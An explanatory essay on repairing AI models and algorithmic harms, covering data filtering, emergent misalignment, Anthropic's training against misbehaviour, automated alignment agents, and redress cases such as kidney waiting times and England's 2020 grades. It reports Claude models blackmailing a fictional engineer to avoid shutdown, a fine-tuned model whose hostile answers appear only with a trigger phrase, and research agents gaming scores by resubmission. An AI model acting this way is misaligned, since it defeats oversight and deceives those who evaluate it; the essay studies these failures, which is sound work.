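Filtering knowledge out of the training data makes it harder to restore than suppressing it after a model has learned it. O'Brien and colleagues' models, trained on filtered data, resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (fragments of text) about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with circuit breaking. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge at all. In Rathi and Radford's largest model, restoring medical ability took 13 times as much text after filtering out medical words as it did after RMU.

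The computing needed to overcome this protection costs little. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the whole attack on one of the 6.9-billion-weight models would cost about $50 in computing. Restoring their own largest protein model cost $47 to $79. O'Brien and colleagues argue that getting suitable text is the greater obstacle, since the harmless stand-in they used cost its makers over $200,000, including the tests. That obstacle is weaker for proteins because public databases already contain the sequences of many viruses.

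Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, their filtered models used it as well as the unfiltered one did. Adding circuit breaking mostly prevented this, but no combination of defenses they tested withstood both further training and a passage in the prompt.

Friedrich and colleagues trained an image generator only on pictures that none of four safety classifiers had flagged, and it still produced unsafe pictures for 13.6% of their prompts. They attribute much of this unsafe output to the model's ability to combine harmless elements. Nine-tenths of the prompts were attempts to provoke unsafe pictures. On ordinary prompts the rate was about 1% regardless of the training data, so filtering mainly protects against people who want a harmful picture. Later fine-tuning on entirely safe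 photographs raised the overall rate for the model with the cleanest training data by 8.7 percentage points.

### When toxic data helps

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a reason to keep some insults and hate speech in training data. They trained small language models on a clean set of web pages mixed with posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, which made up between 0% and 25% of the text. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for one set of prompts.

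| Correction after the first training | Clean data only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering of activations | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering of activations | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with toxic data is worse before correction but better after every type of correction. Li and colleagues attribute this to how the model represents toxicity. When it sees few toxic examples, it mixes toxicity up with other features, so steering it away from toxicity disturbs those features too. More examples give toxicity a more distinct direction in the activations.

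Strong steering still made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so the result with weak steering is more useful. The toxic data also seemed to help against prompts designed to defeat the model's safeguards. With strong steering, these prompts succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 46% for the clean model, but with 200 prompts the difference could be due to chance. The best share of toxic text may differ in larger models.

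O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering works better for weapons than for toxicity. Making a weapon requires precise facts that appear in few documents, so a model that wasn't trained on them can't supply them. Abuse requires no special facts, since a model can piece together an insult from ordinary language, and being able to recognize insults helps it avoid them. The review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also finds, in the evidence so far, that filtering whole fields of science gives lasting protection, whereas filtering toxicity doesn't.

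A model can sometimes learn to refuse questions on a subject that was filtered out of its training data. After training on examples of refusals, Rathi and Radford's model, trained without medical words, refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and refused hardly any other questions. It only had to detect that the subject was unfamiliar. It was poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer couldn't train it to answer questions on neurology but refuse those on infectious disease.

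### Corrected answers and corrected dispositions

Most owners can't retrain a large model for every fault, so they fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They then need to know whether fine-tuning has changed how the model tends to behave across situations or only how it answers in the ones they test.

Suppose the invented lender takes the language model it fine-tuned on the faulty loan records and fine-tunes it again, on corrected examples from the North only. The model could learn that B repays as often as A everywhere, or only in the North. Both rules give the same answers for every northern applicant, so a test in the North can't distinguish them. Under the narrower rule, the lender would still refuse all 160 applicants from B in the South, 96 of whom would repay.

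A test in the South would settle the matter for the lender. But a chatbot's developer can't list every situation in which the model might misbehave, so it has to rely on tests that differ from the training examples.

### ChatGPT and users in distress

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers, had outside clinicians review its definitions and policies, and trained the model to follow the guides. More than 170 clinicians helped, for instance by writing ideal answers or rating the model's. Besides fine-tuning the model, OpenAI sent some sensitive conversations to safer models and added crisis hotlines and reminders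 to take breaks.

| Subject of the conversation | Estimated fall in faulty answers in real use | Fall according to clinicians | Answers that passed the automated test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

The columns don't measure the same improvement, because the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with GPT-5 as of August. The clinicians' more modest figures still deserve the most weight, because the automated test checked answers against the same guides that OpenAI had used in training. A model that had learned the guides would pass even if the guides left out something important.

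The clinicians belonged to a network that OpenAI had set up. Two clinicians judging the same answer agreed 71% to 77% of the time. They would have agreed 50% of the time if each had called half the answers bad at random.

Small errors matter because the service is so large. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Long conversations were a known weakness, but OpenAI estimated that its newest models stayed more than 95% reliable in them on a test it had built from difficult real situations.

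The later evidence also comes from OpenAI, which in May 2026 described "safety summaries" meant to help ChatGPT recognise a risk that becomes clear only over time. In internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without the summaries. This is evidence that the summaries do little harm to ordinary conversations, but it doesn't show whether the 2025 training remains effective in difficult ones. No outside team appears to have repeated OpenAI's measurements on real conversations.

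### How narrow training spreads

Fine-tuning can change far more than the behaviour in the examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

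The insecure code alone was not enough to cause this. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer-security class, the fine-tuned model behaved normally on other questions. The training seems to have taught the model something about the kind of assistant it was, and that depended on why the assistant wrote the code. In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when the prompt included a certain phrase. The resulting model gave hostile answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a test without the phrase would have missed the problem.

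The effect is also easy to reverse. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. They also found that one pattern in the activations was stronger in the misbehaving models, and that it was associated with morally dubious characters in the training text. Developers can look for such a pattern to detect a changed disposition, rather than relying on the model's answers alone. But a similarly small set of other examples might undo the repair.

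*DataShield* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a common set of harmless instructions made the model Qwen2.5 much less safe but had no obvious effect on Llama 3. A model's owner therefore needs to repeat safety tests after every round of fine-tuning, whatever its purpose.

### Training a model with reasons

The most direct evidence on corrected answers and dispositions comes from Anthropic. In 2025, Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models, among others, sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of further training on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in three invented situations designed to elicit these behaviors.

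| Further training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its values | 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that material | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice examples achieved this with 1/28 as much text as the examples in the row above. They were also much less like the test, because in them the user faced the dilemma and the AI had no chance to act. Having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, was crucial. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

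Training on situations like those in the test lowered the rate of misbehaviour in the test but not in a broader automated audit. The model trained on advice did best in that audit. Anthropic saw a similar result with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the artificial temptations. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training also makes the test less useful for detecting the fault.

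In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

These results are good evidence that training a model on reasons carries over to new situations better than training it on examples of conduct alone. But they come from one company's models and tests, and a model can learn to talk about values without acting on them. After the training, the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had not fully adopted the character.

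### Ten failures in small models

AI agents can now do some of this corrective work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, social bias and invented facts. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one processor, and shared the results. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

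Each fault had three to five tests. For a test with a maximum score of 1, the agents' result was

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score),

the share of the possible improvement that they achieved. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that achieved 40% on two tests and nothing on a third would have an ordinary average of 27% but a geometric mean of zero. This pushed the agents towards methods that worked on every test.

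The best methods reduced all ten faults. They worked on a test that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also helped with almost every fault in open-ended conversations with an automated auditor. When the agents had only one test to improve, the gains did not generalize. Varied tests therefore seem to matter for changing a disposition, as varied examples did in Anthropic's work.

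Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because they could try about 150 methods per fault and keep the best, while the humans could not revise their ideas. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the study reported came from those attempts.

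In another trial, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. That version then scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training.

The method requires a fault that someone can already measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that when research is harder to check, agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor humans notice. Chen, Wen and Kirchner checked for lost abilities only in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, and didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

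## What changing the model leaves unrepaired

Retraining, filters and new prompts change only the answers a system gives from then on. When the invented lender corrects its 40 false entries and retrains its model, future applicants from group B get their loans, but the 120 good payers it has already refused get nothing unless somebody reopens their applications. If each of them borrowed $1,000 elsewhere at 37.5% interest instead of the break-even rate of 16.7%, they paid about $25,000 in extra interest in total, which changing the model does not refund.

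Changing the model also doesn't settle whether the organisation should use such a system at all, or how it treats people once the model has given an answer.

### Decisions already made

Owners seldom review a system's past decisions. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns to make organisations abandon harmful algorithms in fields such as policing, hiring and welfare. The researchers found the cases through incident databases, earlier research and conversations with experts, and built a timeline of each from public sources. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems in at least one place. The researchers chose well-documented cases, so this isn't a success rate for campaigns in general.

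Most owners that abandoned a system after using it did not reconsider its past decisions. As far as Johnson and colleagues could tell, employers did not look again at CVs an algorithm had rejected, and officials did not reopen child-welfare investigations they had closed.

Governments have sometimes remedied the harm an algorithm caused, in several cases after legal action. In Idaho, a settlement guaranteed people the home-care budgets they had before an algorithm cut them. Their lawyers had spent 2,000 hours on the case and over $40,000 on experts. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care it had severely cut, but nothing to hundreds of others in a similar position. The Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family it had falsely accused of benefits fraud with the help of an algorithm.

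In a larger study, *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), Xiao, Zou and colleagues used a language model to classify what people and organisations did after each of 1,060 incidents from the AIAAIC repository.

| Type of response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Acknowledgement, such as a company statement or a public protest | 54% |
| Attribution, such as an investigation or a lawsuit | 47% |
| Remedy, such as a fine, compensation or the removal of content | 25% |
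| Reform, such as a redesign, a shutdown or a new law | 20% |

One incident can appear in several rows, so the share with a remedy or a reform is between 25% and 45%. The researchers separately reviewed the incidents by hand and counted 671 (63%) with some tangible outcome beyond words, but that figure includes investigations that had consequences. Few of these outcomes helped the people harmed. Fines usually go to the state, and only 65 incidents (6%) led to compensation. The study relies mostly on news reports, so it may miss private payments by companies.

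### Waiting time for kidney transplants

American transplant policy is the best evidence that an institution can repair past decisions on a large scale. Because of the old race-based kidney equation, many Black patients had begun to accumulate waiting time too late. According to OPTN, the national transplant network, a rule requiring race-neutral estimates took effect on 27 July 2022. That rule helped new patients, and a second, described in UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*, took effect on 5 January 2023 and required hospitals to identify Black candidates who would have qualified earlier without the old equation and backdate their waiting time.

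By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received credit for a total of 51,061 years, according to HealthDay. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports a median gain of 1.7 years, compared with an average wait of three to five years. The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change and then levelled off. During the study, 7,484 candidates with credit received a kidney, though some would have received one anyway.

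The credit could have harmed other candidates by giving Black patients kidneys that the others would have received. The other candidates' transplant rate did not change significantly, but this does not rule out harm. Black patients made up 31% of candidates, so even if every extra kidney they received would otherwise have gone to another candidate, the others' rate would have fallen by only about 2.4 per 1,000. The overall growth in transplants could have hidden a fall of that size.

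Fewer than one in three Black candidates received credit. Some may not have qualified because doctors discovered their disease only when their kidneys failed. Others may have missed out because their hospital lacked the staff to search for old laboratory results. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes 274 eligible patients at one transplant centre. Of these, 109 received credit and 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records. Another 26 already had a transplant, 26 were no longer on the list, and nine had died.

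### England's exam grades in 2020

English students got redress much faster. After the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic, the exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to adjust the grades teachers had predicted, so that results would resemble those of earlier years. When A-level results came out on 13 August 2020, the model had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, according to Research Professional News (2020). Four days later, Taylor (2020) announced in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* that students would receive the teachers' grade or the model's, whichever was higher.

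Ofqual could change the grades within days because it already had an alternative grade for every student, and its rule left nobody with a lower grade than before. But in a statement to Parliament, Ofqual (2020) acknowledged that the episode had disrupted university admissions and would affect the next year's students, who would compete for the same opportunities.

Both cases suggest that an owner can repair past decisions if it has kept the records and can still provide what it withheld. The lender could write to all 200 people it refused in group B, since its corrected model would approve them all. But a loan offered now would come too late for a business that closed last year because it couldn't get one.

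### When accuracy makes things worse

Reducing a model's errors helps people only if they benefit from its correct answers. Johnson and colleagues point out that a more effective surveillance system could still violate civil rights. Suppose the police photograph 1,000 people at a lawful protest, and their system recognises 60% of them. Improving it to recognise 99% would expose 390 more people. If the original system works less well on Black faces, equalising its accuracy mainly exposes more Black protesters.

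A more accurate fraud detection model can do more harm if it leads an office to investigate more people. Suppose a welfare office investigates 1,000 people a year, and 30% of them have done nothing wrong. A better model lowers that share to 10%, and the office responds by investigating 5,000. The number of innocent people under investigation rises from 300 to 500. It would have fallen to 100 if the office had kept to 1,000 investigations, so the benefit of accuracy depends on how many people the office chooses to investigate. Accuracy also doesn't answer every legal objection. A Dutch court ordered the government to stop using a system for detecting benefits fraud because it violated people's right to privacy.

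It is harder to tell whether a better model would have helped with England's exam grades. Ofqual's chair wrote that the model had worked exactly as intended and that a "better" algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable. Students objected to losing a university place because of a statistical prediction, without the chance to sit an exam. But the government, in its announcement *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*, blamed "too many inconsistent and unfair outcomes", which suggests that a better model might have helped.

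Both accounts are partly right. Ofqual had known that its method could not standardise very small classes, which favoured private schools in particular, and a better design might have reduced that advantage. Ofqual also had an interest in blaming the task rather than its own work. But Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland withdrew similar models the same summer, which supports Ofqual's view that the problem was not limited to one design.

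### What replaces the system

When an organisation abandons a model, a person usually still has to make the decision, and may be just as biased. Amsterdam's caseworkers were also biased. Ofqual warned that teachers vary considerably in how generously they grade, and that relying on teachers' grades alone might increase social disadvantage. According to its own analysis, students with A and A* grades in poorer areas did relatively better with the model's adjustments than without them.

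This is a good reason to test the replacement as carefully as the model. It is less persuasive when the owner adopted the system to make decisions harsher. Johnson and colleagues describe owners who valued automation because nurses and letting agents had "too much empathy" to cut care or raise rents. Returning those decisions to people could restore some useful leniency. In other cases, nobody needs to make the decision. If a landlord drops a plan to install face recognition at the entrance, as tenants in Brooklyn demanded, the tenants can keep using keys.

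### Twitter's cropping tool

From 2018, Twitter used a model to crop photographs in its timeline. The model, trained on records of where people look in pictures, scored every part of a new picture, and the software centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. In September 2020, users posted examples in which the tool seemed to select white faces over Black ones. Twitter had tested it before launch, and wrote in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* that its analyses so far had found no racial or gender bias.

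Twitter then ran a larger test on random pairs of photographs of people from different groups. At parity, the tool would choose each group half the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports a 4% departure from parity in favour of white people over Black people, and 8% in favour of women over men. The departure in favour of white people was 7% among women and 2% among men. The test did not support another complaint, that the tool focused on women's bodies. About three crops in 100 missed the head, and those showed things like the number on a sports shirt.

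Twitter's researchers Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra explained in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021) that choosing the highest-scoring point can amplify small differences. If one face scores 0.81 and another 0.80, this rule always selects the first. Twitter could have changed the rule, which is part of g, for instance by choosing at random in proportion to the scores. It would then select the first face only 50.3% of the time.

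But Twitter judged that even a cropping tool that treated groups perfectly equally would stop people from presenting themselves as they wished, and concluded that cropping was "a decision best made by people". By May 2021 its phone apps showed photos of standard proportions in full and let users preview them before posting. Twitter also published its analysis and code so others could check the results.

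The cropping system was unusually easy to give up because showing the whole image takes little effort and few other processes depended on the crop. Johnson and colleagues found that stand-alone products were much easier to abandon than algorithms built into a bureaucracy. For example, after courts ruled against algorithms that allocated care, officials had to develop a new process quickly.

### The institution around the model

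Some harms come from an organisation's aims or budget. Suppose 1,000 disabled people each need 40 hours of care a week, but the state pays for only 32,000 of those 40,000 hours. Even a perfect model could only change who goes without the other 8,000.

An organisation's procedures can also do harm. Nobody in Arkansas could explain to one home care recipient why the algorithm had reduced their hours, and better predictions would not have provided an explanation. In England, students unhappy with their grades were supposed to be able to sit an exam in the autumn. But schools stayed closed for longer than expected and universities did not guarantee to hold places, so this option was of little use to many of them.

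Even abandoning a system may only move the harm elsewhere. After Palo Alto and other cities dropped PredPol, which predicts where crimes will occur, its maker still had contracts with dozens of American cities. The company later renamed itself Geolitica, and in 2023 SoundThinking, another police-technology company, acquired some of its intellectual property.

The transplant policy is a partial counter-example. Black patients received more transplants after the policy corrected a formula and its past effects, without a wider reform of the health system. But a new equation can't help patients who never see a kidney specialist. The gains have since flattened, according to ConsultantLive, and experts point to the barriers that keep patients from getting on the list.

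### Testing whether a repair worked

An announcement that a company has fixed a problem is weak evidence of a fix. Five tests, applied here to the lender, would give better evidence.

| Test | What the lender would do | What the test could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the original failure | Resubmit the 200 refused applications from B | The repair doesn't work |
| Try close variants | Change details such as the neighbourhood | The repair covers only the reported cases |
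| Check other groups | Compare decisions with true repayment in A, and among women in B | The harm has moved to somebody else |
| Check every product | Test the website, the branch software and the pricing tool | One of them still uses the old score |
| Repeat after updates | Run all the tests again whenever the model changes | An update has undone the repair |

The tester should run the same tests on the old version, because a good result means little if the old version would have passed too. Reuters' retests of Grok had too few trials to rule out chance. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. So 300 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of 1%, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a million uses.

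Planned tests also miss problems that nobody thought to look for. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a team that spent months reducing racial and gender bias in image-captioning software. The team learned only after launch that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". An owner therefore needs a way for users to report failures after the repair, and someone to turn those reports into new tests.

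### Who can run the tests

The owner can run all five tests because it has the model, its earlier versions and the records of past decisions. But it also has the most to gain from a good result, so a regulator with the power to demand the same access is a better judge. Regulators and other government bodies took part in 220 of the 357 investigations that Xiao and colleagues counted.

Outsiders can test a public product by sending it many queries, creating accounts with different characteristics or recruiting users to help. Researchers have audited Meta's system by buying advertisements. The study *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* tested Google's cropping tool through an interface the company offers to software developers. But outsiders can rarely compare a new version with the old one unless the owner keeps both available. The owner can also withdraw their access.

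Systems inside a government office are harder to test because the public can't send them queries. Jordan's government, for example, has refused to publish the poverty indicators that its algorithm uses to allocate cash assistance. In Missouri, legal-aid groups and researchers still managed to estimate the effects of a proposed algorithm before the state used it, by working with home-care nurses who filled in assessments for 1,200 patients.

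Checking whether people received redress requires their individual records. According to OPTN (2025), every kidney transplant programme had to submit a signed statement by 3 January 2024 that it had notified its candidates and requested credit for all those eligible. A hospital that had never found a patient's old laboratory results could sign in good faith, so an auditor would need the medical files to find patients the hospital had missed.

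Even a thorough test may not lead to repairs if nobody has to act on the results. New York City requires employers to publish audits of the AI systems they use in hiring but, as Xiao and colleagues note, does not require them to correct discrimination found in an audit.
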